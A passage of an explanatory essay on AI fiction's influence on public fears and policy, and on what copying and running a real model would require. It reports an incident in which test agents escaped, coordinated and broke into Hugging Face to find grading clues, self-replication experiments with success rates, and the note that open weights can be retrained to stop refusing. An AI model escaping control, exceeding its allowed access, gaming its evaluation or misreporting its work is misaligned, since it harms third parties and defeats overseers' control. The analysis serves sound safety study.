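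Writers on AI risk have more to prove, because they are asking for burdensome precautions. They would need to show that models with ordinary goals and no instruction to survive still resist shutdown or take resources in ways that harm people. They would also need to show that this tendency persists despite better training as models become more capable, and that it could become strong enough to disempower humanity.

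## What the public and governments have taken from the stories

Far more people have seen a film about a dangerous machine than have read Omohundro or Bostrom. In a 2016 CBS News poll cited in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), only 19 per cent of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. The films' influence is hard to measure because so few people have avoided them. Researchers have instead counted newspaper articles, asked people where their ideas come from, and run experiments in which they remind some people of films or give them something frightening to read. The effects in these experiments are more modest than the films' popularity would suggest.

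### Thirty years of newspaper articles

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles published between January 1986 and mid-2016. They found over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, and paid three people to read each one and mark which hopes and fears from a list appeared in it. One of the fears was loss of control, with Skynet and the film *Ex Machina* as examples. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that raised this fear had more than tripled since the 1980s.

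This trend rests on only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, and a paragraph counted as a mention if just one of its three readers marked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on another fear, the military use of AI, 81 per cent of the marked paragraphs expressed it. At the same rate, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. These mistakes could create a rise by themselves only if readers made more of them in later articles. Over the whole period, the newspaper also published two to three times as many optimistic articles about AI as pessimistic ones.

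The timing of newspaper coverage fits poorly with the idea that Hollywood caused the fear of losing control of AI. In Fast and Horvitz's study of the *New York Times*, the subject keyword "science fiction" was most closely associated with AI in the early 1990s, around the release of *Terminator 2*, but the fear became much more common only in the later years of the study. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2009 article about computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had helped to organise that debate, so at least some of the coverage came from researchers' own warnings. The films may still have made editors keener to print those warnings, but a count of articles can't show whether they did.

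### What people say when researchers ask

Newspapers show what journalists wrote, which may not be what their readers feared. Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), in *Scary Robots*, surveyed 1,078 people in the United Kingdom, with weights to make the sample nationally representative. They described four hopes and four fears about AI and asked whether people had heard of each one, how they felt about it and whether they expected it to come true. These are the results for the fears:

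| Fear | What AI might lead to | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | Over-reliance on machines, which replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Uprising | Computers more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Alienation | People who prefer AI's company to one another's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | People who are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

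The more people had heard of a fear, the more people expected it to come true. Concern did not follow this pattern. Only a fifth of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI's company, yet this idea worried more respondents than computers becoming more powerful than us. Repeating a story may therefore do more to make a future seem likely than to make it seem frightening. Four fears are too few to establish this, and people may talk most about the futures they already expect.

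Despite its name, the Uprising statement didn't mention a rebellion, so someone could think it likely without expecting a war with machines. The survey also contains little direct evidence about films, since only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of them named *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, probably because its title repeats the survey's subject, and two named *The Terminator*. A quarter of the people who described AI in their own words talked about robots, perhaps partly because of film and television, but Cave and colleagues say that 14 people are too few to support any conclusion about the influence of fiction.

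Many more people mention films and television when asked directly. Kelley, Yang and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019, and 40 per cent said that they had learned about AI from films or television shows. Slightly more named social media (45 per cent) or television reports (42 per cent), and only 13 per cent named their own use of AI products. One American respondent asked whether nobody watched films, because it "ALWAYS ends badly". When asked what feelings AI brought to mind, 33 per cent of Canadians gave worried answers, compared with only 9 per cent of Indians. Respondents on Indian survey panels tend to give answers that they think will please, which may explain part of the gap. Hollywood films circulate in both countries, so they are unlikely to explain the rest.

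Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, looked more closely at how people use the films. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and asked separately what futures the students could imagine and what they expected to happen. Fifty brought up science fiction unprompted. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight had mentioned it anyway. Another student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

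Few of these students believed the films. Two called them highly realistic and six entirely unrealistic, while most thought they exaggerated a real problem or showed something 100 to 200 years away. The students found it much harder to describe a good future, and seldom got beyond smart homes and robots that wash the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter conclude that science fiction affects what people can picture more than what they expect. The evidence fits that conclusion, though an interviewer who asks for a very negative future is almost inviting students to name a film instead of explaining, as one did when she answered "Like the Matrix!"

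Surveys conflict on whether people who watch more science fiction are more or less supportive of AI. In some American surveys they are more supportive, perhaps because people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, finds that the genre's influence on the public depends heavily on context.

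### Experiments with films and frightening stories

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested the influence of films on attitudes to autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision. They published the experiment in 2018 and summarised it in Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science-fiction films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. Half the sample answered these questions before giving their opinions on the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered them afterwards. A simplified version of the analysis is

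opposition = a + b × films + c × reminder + d × films × reminder,

where "films" is how much science fiction a person has seen and "reminder" is 1 if the film questions came first and 0 if they came later. Averaged over the whole sample, the reminder made no significant difference. But b was positive, so people who had seen more science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and d was positive too, so the reminder strengthened the opposition of the heaviest viewers.

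Young and Carpenter controlled who received the reminder but not who had watched the films, so b is only a correlation. The reminder does seem to have affected science-fiction fans, though something else about them could explain why they responded to it. The experiment found no overall effect, but it could have missed a small one, because with 500 people in each half, chance alone can produce a gap of about six percentage points on a yes-or-no question. It also tested only a reminder, so if the films had changed everyone's opinion years earlier, both halves would have given the same answers.

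The phrase "killer robots" made no difference either, which matches an earlier survey by Carpenter. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons use the phrase, and their opponents accuse them of frightening the public with it. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter writes that journalists and bloggers, not the campaigners, made most of the science-fiction comparisons in that debate.

In a later study, *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake or a dangerous chatbot. Some versions followed one victim and others gave statistics. Concern rose after every story, and the most compelling one was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only victim's story that the researchers had invented rather than taken from news reports.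 Either the use of fiction or the subject could explain its effect, since a nerve agent is more frightening than a deepfake. The stories were mostly about people misusing AI or about faulty products, so they provide little evidence about the fear that a machine will escape control.

An event at Harvard University in March 2026 dealt more directly with that fear. It centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the story of Sable. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after it. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs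 and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book. The survey also cannot separate the effect of Sable's story from that of the book's arguments or the discussion at the event.

A story can also make a danger feel closer without changing what people want done about it. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes simulations of the future that people wrote with an AI, each fitted to the person's own life. The simulations made two long-term risks feel close, one involving satellites and the other cuts in science funding, but they changed attitudes less reliably. The link between closeness and attitudes was weaker for science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer opinions about it. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage as the satellite risk in the previous two years. If that explanation is right,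 a new film about AI may change fewer minds now than *The Terminator* could have in 1984, when most viewers had never thought about the subject.

In three experiments with 10,800 people, which Neuroscience News reported in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the critics' complaint that such fears distract people from present harms. Headlines about catastrophe made readers more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint. But parliaments have limited time, so talk of catastrophe could still crowd out other problems there.

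### Two presidents at Camp David

Governments are harder to study because researchers can't run experiments on their leaders. The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's viewing of *WarGames*, which the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016). In the film, a teenager looking for computer games has his computer dial one telephone number after another, much as Benford's VIRUS does. He reaches a military computer and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The military computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch nuclear missiles.

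Reagan saw the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. At a White House meeting the following Wednesday, he described the plot to his advisers and a group of members of Congress, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the President thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on the security of government computers and communications.

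Kaplan names the film, the question and the person who answered it, so his account is unusually strong evidence that a film affected policy. But the film's idea came from an expert, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation who had been warning about the security of shared computers since 1967. The screenwriters consulted him while working on the script, and he told them that a supposedly closed military computer might well have a telephone line, because officers liked to work from home. The government had paid for some of Ware's research but largely ignored it, and the film brought his warning to the President.

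The directive dealt with only one part of the film's plot, outsiders breaking into computers, and not with a computer that takes control of the missiles. It also gave the National Security Agency so much authority over civilian systems that Congress objected, and a 1987 law moved much of that work to a civilian agency. The film may have determined when the government acted, but it offered no guidance on which agency should be in charge.

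The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker. The Associated Press reported in October 2023 that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is an AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening scenes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, the film gave him plenty more to worry about. That month Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government.

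Reed was there, but he described the film as adding to a worry, not as the reason for the order. He also said that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and heard voices cloned by AI. Biden had met the heads of AI companies in May 2023, two months before the film opened, so the White House was already working on AI. Vessey's inquiry depended on Reagan's question, but no part of the order depends on the film in that way. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

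### Skynet Day

People returned to the films for comparisons in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its AI had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. An Associated Press article carried by WTOP called "Skynet Day" the new shorthand for 22 July, when the news alarmed people around the world. The article compared the intrusion to *The Terminator*, to the velociraptors in *Jurassic Park* learning to open a door, and to HAL reading the astronauts' lips. It also quoted Logan Graham of Anthropic, who had told his team to remember the intrusion as "the first true AI safety incident".

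The comparison with the velociraptors fits better than the one with Skynet. In *Jurassic Park*, people trust a barrier because they have underestimated what is behind it. Similarly, the AI here did something its makers hadn't anticipated and reached the computers of a company that had no part in the test. These features of the old stories matter most to anyone responsible for containing an AI.

Comparing the intrusion to Skynet adds features that the intrusion lacked. The article says that the Skynet of the films is "not at hand", but it also describes the danger as technology that people push forward until it becomes self-aware. The intrusion didn't require self-awareness or a wish to survive. On NPR in September, the correspondent Geoff Brumfiel explained that nobody had told the agents to break in, and that they did so in the course of working on a task. That is much closer to Omohundro's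 chess robot than to Skynet. Brumfiel also spoke of 1,200 agents coordinating with one another, whereas Skynet is a single mind. Readers who expect a machine to become self-aware before it becomes dangerous may be falsely reassured when they see no sign of self-awareness.

After discussing the intrusion, the Associated Press article also turned to Lavender, a system that the Israeli military has used to help select targets in its recent wars. Lavender ranks people from 0 to 100 by how likely they are to be militants. A Reddit user had responded to it with "Skynet is Here". Lavender raises grave questions, although the military says that its analysts examine each target independently. But the people who run Lavender want it to find targets, whereas OpenAI did not want its agents to attack Hugging Face. The dispute over Lavender is about what people choose to do with a machine, while the intrusion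 raises the question of whether they can stop one. Using the name Skynet for both problems makes it easy to propose the wrong remedy.

Skynet Day accounts for only part of the public worry that followed it. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* compared American opinion in 2024 and 2025 and found no improvement, even as more people used AI. Americans were already most concerned that AI would have unintended consequences. By the NPR broadcast on 20 September, they had also heard warnings from people inside the industry. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic that month, told NPR that an AI that went rogue could "utterly dominate us". A poll taken in late September would measure the combined effect of the intrusion, the warnings and the films that journalists used to explain both.

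### Distortion or a way to think

In 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, urged policymakers not to be guided by what it called "techno-pocalypse" films. It jokingly suggested that the Academy Awards add a category for them, with *Avengers: Age of Ultron* among the nominees. Its serious objection was that frightened governments may pass laws that slow useful research, and that a ban can be hard to lift once people are used to it. *Apocalypse Delayed* quotes Yisong Yue, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, who accepts that AI could do a lot of harm but says that the harm "will not be anything like what's in these movies".

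Campaigners on AI risk complain about the films too. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, told Scientific American that every early article about the institute's work had a Terminator in it. She objects that the image makes AI seem malevolent, which real systems aren't. Vicsek and Pinter also warn that people may dismiss a real concern because it sounds like a film. The cryptographer Matthew Green came close to doing so in 2023 when he divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

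The political scientist Daniel Drezner responded to Green's remark by defending the films in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argues that people judge a new danger by the examples that come to mind most easily. History contains very few examples of a new technology threatening to end the world, so people, including experts, reach for fictional ones. He is surprised that this doesn't happen more often. Military officials have also found the films useful. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the phrase "the Terminator conundrum" for the problem that weapons might become able to decide to kill before people had agreed on rules for them.

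Drezner explains why people turn to fiction, but even natural comparisons can mislead. Their effect depends largely on what officials do next. Reagan asked whether *WarGames* could happen, and General Vessey investigated. If Vessey had found the computers secure, the government would have lost only a week of staff time. The film did the most good by raising a question that somebody could check, and it would have done harm if Reagan had treated its plot as the answer. Loss of control of AI is harder to check because experts still disagree about it, so a president who asked the same question after *Mission: Impossible* could have received several incompatible answers.

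The Future of Life Institute has responded by paying for different stories. It runs a contest for descriptions of worlds in which AI has gone well, and it helped set up another for television scripts. The contests might supply the hopeful plots that the students in Budapest lacked, but such stories may be harder to write. In the script that won the first television contest, AI serves everyone in a town equally well, until a murder upsets the residents.

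## What copying and running a real model requires

Researchers have begun to ask whether stories about self-copying programs could really happen, as President Reagan asked about the plot of *WarGames*. A present-day model is harder to move than the machine minds in novels, which could usually be moved in a sentence or two. A person or program must obtain the model's weights, send them to another machine, and find hardware that can run them. If the model is spread over several machines, they also need fast connections to each other. Keeping the model running then takes money and maintenance.

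### Getting hold of the weights

Ryan's P-1 could read its own code because it controlled the computers it ran on. Most leading AI models have no such access. A company that sells the use of a model keeps the weights on its own servers, where software calculates every reply. A hosted model may work as an agent, taking actions such as running commands to complete a task. The commands usually run on a separate computer that exchanges only text with the servers. An agent could take over that entire computer and still not find its own weights there, which would make it, in von Neumann's terms, a constructor with no access to its own description.

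Other developers, including the Chinese company Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, publish their weights for anyone to download. Much of the plot in stories about escaped programs concerns how the program gets out, but these developers release their models deliberately. An agent that runs on one of these open-weight models can download a fresh copy of itself from a public website instead of stealing one. The developer can't recall the weights, because people all over the world have saved them.

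### Size, transfer and hardware

The size of a model depends on how many weights, or parameters, it has and how precisely a computer stores each one:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

A model with 27 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up 54 gigabytes (GB). Some open-weight models have about a trillion parameters, and one with 1.05 trillion at 8 bits each takes up 1,050 GB. All of P-1's mainframes together had about a ninth of the memory that the smaller model needs for its weights alone.

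To run at a useful speed, the weights must fit into the memory of an accelerator, a chip that does many calculations at once. A common type has 80 GB. These are the results for the two models, if nothing interrupts the transfer:

| | 27 billion parameters at 16 bits | 1.05 trillion parameters at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the weights | 54 GB | 1,050 GB |
| Transfer at 100 megabits a second | 1 hour 12 minutes | 23 hours 20 minutes |
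| Transfer at 1 gigabit a second | 7 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 80 GB accelerators needed to hold the weights | 1 | 14 |

Even the slowest of these transfers takes less than a day, so transfer time would not stop a program that could wait that long. But sending a terabyte out of a company's network is much easier to notice than sending Morris's worm was.

Hardware is a stricter limit. The smaller model fits on a single 80 GB accelerator, with 26 GB left for the text it is processing. The larger one needs fourteen accelerators just to load, and they must be linked by very fast cables because they exchange results at every step. Accelerators with more memory reduce the number needed, but few computers on the Internet have even one, whereas Morris's worm found thousands of suitable machines.

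### One model on many machines

In fiction, a mind too big for one computer simply spreads over many. Engineers can also split a real model across computers. The model passes text through a series of layers, so they can put the first tenth of the layers on one computer, the next tenth on another, and so on. The model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, and each depends on those before it, so the signal must pass through all ten computers before the model can start on the next one.

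Suppose that the hosts are far apart and each hop between them takes 50 milliseconds. Counting the hop back to the start, the travel time is

10 hops × 0.05 seconds = 0.5 seconds for each word-piece,

1,000 word-pieces × 0.5 seconds = 500 seconds, or 8 minutes 20 seconds.

A thousand word-pieces fill perhaps a page and a half. If the ten hosts were in one room and each hop took a hundredth of a millisecond, the travel time for that text would total a tenth of a second. Agents often write far more than a page, and at half a second per word-piece, a million word-pieces would take nearly six days.

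That delay is acceptable for some work. Vinge's Mailman takes a day or two to answer its messages, and a model spread across continents could reply at least that fast. Engineers can also reduce the delay by having a small model predict several word-pieces ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass. The hosts can also handle several conversations at once, so the delay reduces their total output less than it reduces the speed of any one reply.

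Reliability is a worse problem. If each host has a 5 per cent chance of going offline on a given day, the chance that all ten stay up is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60,

and losing any one of them stops the model. Spare hosts would help, as spare segments help Brunner's tapeworm, but each one has to be another suitable machine.

### Rent and upkeep

Running a model costs money for as long as it runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent of one 80 GB accelerator at $1 to $2 an hour, or about $9,000 to $18,000 a year for the smaller model. Fourteen accelerators at the same price would cost about $120,000 to $250,000 a year. A runaway copy would have to earn this money or find somebody to pay it, and the firm renting out the machine could switch it off at any time.

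Running on somebody else's machine without permission avoids the rent, but the owner may find the copy and erase it, so the program must keep replacing the copies it loses. Suppose each copy lasts ten days, the median time that Air and colleagues cite for a company to detect an intruder. A population of 100 copies then loses ten a day. If one attempt in three succeeds, the program needs 30 attempts a day to stay the same size. If only one in a thousand succeeds, it needs 10,000, and every failure is another chance for somebody to notice the program.

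Benford's VIRUS could hide its small charges in other customers' bills, but a copy of a large model occupies an entire expensive chip, which its owner probably bought for another purpose and will want to use.

### Testing the parts

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested many of these abilities separately in *RepliBench*, which consists of 20 families of tasks, using seven leading models of the time. The tasks took place in simulated settings, with imitation payment services and cloud companies. In one family, an agent had to install a set of weights and a working agent on other machines, and the new agent then had to do the same.

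The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when AISI used only the hardest versions of the tasks. A "score" here is the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. If each try succeeds with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰,

which passes 50 per cent when p is only about 7 per cent. A model could therefore reach the threshold on a task that it fails more than nine times out of ten. Repeated tries may be enough for a program that can fail in private. They are less useful when a failed attempt alerts a security team or closes an account.

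The models were good at tasks with clear procedures, such as renting a suitable server or making a payment in cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a test modelled on banks' identity checks, and they struggled to take weights from a server with realistic defences or to set up an agent that would keep running reliably. AISI expected models to do better on identity checks as they became better at making images.

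RepliBench is better at ruling out replication than at proving it. According to AISI, a model that can't do one of the necessary steps probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each step separately may still fail to do them in sequence. AISI also found that some models claimed to have finished tasks they had never begun, and that some refused to continue after realising the setting was simulated. The models' scores may therefore understate what they could do.

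### Testing the whole sequence

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation in California, tested the steps together. They gave an agent a single instruction to break into another computer and set up a working copy of a model on it. The target computer had suitable accelerators and no defences, and it ran a small web application in which the researchers had planted one easy weakness. The agent had the computer's address. The researchers counted a run as a success if the new copy answered questions.

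The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The hosted Claude and GPT models couldn't, so the researchers put the weights of a Qwen model on the agent's computer for them to copy instead. Some models refused to take part in some of the runs. The headline figures leave those runs out, which makes a large difference for a few models:

| Model | Weights copied | Successes when it didn't refuse | Successes in all runs |
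|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Its own | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen's | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen's | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
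| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen's | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate, but it never replicated itself. It installed a different company's model and gave that model its instructions. This may be enough for a criminal who wants more working agents, but it would be less useful to Omohundro's chess robot, which needs copies that share its goal. A model can easily pass on instructions, but any preferences it has learned are in its weights, and Opus's weights stayed on Anthropic's servers.

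Installing the model was often harder than breaking in, though fiction tends to treat the break-in as the climax and the rest as automatic. Claude Opus 4.5 took over the target in all 37 runs in which it agreed to try, and copied the weights in 32. It started the software that runs the model in 26 runs, but got an answer from the new copy in only 6.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In a series of runs with the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent for the original, 9 per cent for a copy, and 6 per cent for a copy of a copy. If each had only one attempt, the chance of completing all three steps would be

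0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The targets differed at each step, so the fall doesn't show that copies get worse. In a separate demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter model went from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped it there. The run is good evidence that such a chain is possible, but one success can't show how often it would work.

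At roughly an hour per copy, a model could in theory double every hour and pass a million copies in about twenty hours, whereas Gerrold's garbled VIRUS needed twenty days. But it would also need a million machines, each with free accelerators and a weakness it could exploit. The chain in the experiment had three machines, all of which the researchers had prepared.

### Objections and replies

Security experts outside Palisade mostly accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, points out in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a full language model is far larger than an ordinary worm. He says that one as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos couldn't feasibly replicate itself currently, and he worries more about criminals using agents to speed up familiar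 attacks. Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls the system "a worm with a planner attached". Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compares many of the test environments to "soft jelly" in remarks reported in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expects much less frightening results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

Air and colleagues concede most of this in their paper. They write that real systems would have several layers of defence and would rarely leave passwords where their test targets did. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable servers with the right accelerators. They reply that their work concerns what happens after a break-in, and that other researchers have found models improving quickly at breaking in. They also argue that moving a large model is less conspicuous than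 the critics suppose, because companies that work with AI do it every day.

That is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but the 81 per cent measures how often Claude Opus 4.6 could complete the sequence when the first step was easy. It is weak evidence of how often a model would succeed against a typical company. Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, went further when he told The Guardian that the world was rapidly approaching a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy its weights to thousands of computers. In his organisation's study, the hosted models had no opportunity to take their own weights, and no model had to find its own targets.

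The agents were also following instructions. According to Air and colleagues, AISI had reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests by the end of 2025, even though the success rate it measured rose from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. They also cite an experiment in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under work pressure and had access to a group of computers. These findings are compatible, since a model that does not generally try to copy itself may still do so when copying would help with a task.

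### Seven hundred agents and one set of weights

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to complete a task, and they did not need to copy themselves onto anyone else's machines. OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model and a public one, GPT-5.6 Sol, could exploit software flaws, and had turned off some of their usual safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without Internet access.

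Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 says no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave notes for one another in a service they all used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, counts about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

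The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 workers, or processing units, in Hugging Face's live systems, gained administrator-level access to part of those systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR concludes that they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was marked. They recognised that the attack was outside their assignment but joined it anyway, partly because they thought the results would help their fellow agents.

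OpenAI's report describes no copying of model weights but doesn't expressly rule it out. METR's report can't settle the question because METR did not investigate how far the break-in extended. An explicit answer is more important because agents also gained administrator-level control over part of OpenAI's own research systems on 19 July. OpenAI locked down the research model's weights by 23 July and later moved them to restricted storage. In an update to its first public account, OpenAI (2026) says it deactivated and encrypted the model. A company might take these steps as a precaution even if nobody had touched the weights.

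The agents had no need to move their weights. About 95 per cent of the agents, by METR's estimate, were instances of the research model. Instances are cheap because an accelerator can read a weight from memory once and use it in many conversations. Every extra conversation needs only some working memory of its own. Suppose that the fourteen accelerators holding the trillion-parameter model can serve 50 instances at a time. Serving 700 instances then takes

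700 ÷ 50 × 14 = 196 accelerators.

If each instance needed its own copy of the weights on separate hardware, it would take 9,800. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its models, but they show why a company can start another thousand instances far more easily than an escaped model could find hardware for a thousand copies.

The instances in July began with different tasks and no prior contact, and one of them exclaimed in its written reasoning that it had found other agents. They divided up the work, invented rules for holding or vetoing one another's actions, and sometimes got in one another's way. Few of the older stories have anything quite like this. Dneprov's crabs fight one another, and the segments of Brunner's tapeworm are parts of one program. *AI 2027* comes closer with OpenBrain's many copies of Agent-3, but it was written when there were already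 language models to observe.

Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. This fits, but doesn't confirm, Bostrom's argument that a program with exact duplicates needn't protect any one of them. Other agents sometimes pressed them to volunteer, and a researcher suggested to METR that the volunteers might have learned to cooperate in training. METR's staff also warn that the AI agents they used to read most of the transcripts made mistakes.

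Because the weights stayed where they were, OpenAI could halt every instance without finding them one by one, as the Xerox researchers could with their stop packet. Many runs ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all use of the research model. Nobody could have shut down all of Palisade's copies this way if they had been on strangers' machines.

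The switch did little to help Hugging Face because OpenAI didn't know it needed to use it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the same series of tests but advised that the tests didn't need to be stopped. After agents overloaded the software service in early July, OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. It detected the next suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

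Stopping an instance also doesn't erase what it has written. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Nothing had copied itself from the old agents to the new ones, which had different weights but could read the keys.

### Which limits are weakening

Models keep getting better at a given size. Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters took over Palisade's target in 9 of 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, of the same size, took over the target in 25 of 31 runs and produced 4 copies. The difference in copies could be luck, since all four would fall in the newer model's runs by chance about one time in twelve. The increase in takeovers is much harder to explain by chance, as is Claude's rise from 2 successes in 36 to 29 in 36 over nine months.

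Hardware requirements are also falling. Storing the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter shrinks it from 54 GB to 13.5 GB, so it fits on a good gaming card, though it loses some accuracy. Air and colleagues describe the model as within reach of consumer hardware, but they ran it on an 80 GB accelerator and haven't shown that a compressed version on a home computer would do as well. Anyone without an accelerator can rent one for a few hours for the price of a coffee. Anyone with open weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing, which matters because refusals account for most of the largest Qwen model's failed runs.

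The security around hosted weights is more durable, as long as companies maintain it. They have a strong commercial reason to do so, because a rival with the weights could offer the same service without paying to train the model. Spies might still steal the weights, as they do in *AI 2027*, but they would need accelerators to run the model, and many of them for the largest models.

As long as it runs, every copy also needs a chip, electricity and somebody to pay for both. This gives the companies that own and rent out accelerators unusual control, because they can see which customers are using their machines and disconnect any of them without the model developer's agreement. The administrators in Ryan's novel could have found and disconnected P-1 in the same way if they had checked the bills.

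## What happens when AI models are trained on the stories

Some researchers suspect that stories about AI affect whether a model tries to escape. Developers train language models on enormous collections of text, including science fiction, plot summaries of the *Terminator* films and long arguments about AI risk. If a model learns from this text that AIs deceive people and resist being switched off, it may do the same when given real work.

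Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against its developers' intentions, and they call it self-fulfilling misalignment when the cause is training on text about misaligned AI. Alexander Turner, who published the 2021 theorems on power-seeking, coined the term. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*, published under the name TurnTrout (2025), he warned that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about the bad goals of powerful models makes it more likely to adopt such goals. He has also said the idea is still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

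### How a model could take a role from fiction

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word or part of a word in existing text. To do this well, it has to recognize what kind of text it is continuing. Suppose a prompt describes an AI that reads its company's email and learns that an executive is about to shut the AI down and is having an affair. This reads more like the opening of a thriller than an account of ordinary office work, and in a thriller the AI would use the affair to blackmail the executive.

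Developers then train the model further to answer as a helpful assistant. That training usually decides how the model behaves, but it can't cover every situation. Where it gives no guidance, a simplified version of the theory is

chance of blackmail = t × b + (1 − t) × s,

where t is the chance that the model continues the prompt as a thriller, b is how often AIs in thrillers resort to blackmail, and s is how often they do so in ordinary office writing. With invented values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.01, the chance is about 40 per cent. If the prompt looked less like a thriller and t fell to 0.2, the chance would be 11 per cent. If t stayed at 0.8 but the model had learned from thrillers in which AIs behave better, so that b was 0.1, it would be 8 per cent. The theory therefore predicts that changing the prompt and changing the stories should both work.

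### Training models with different stories

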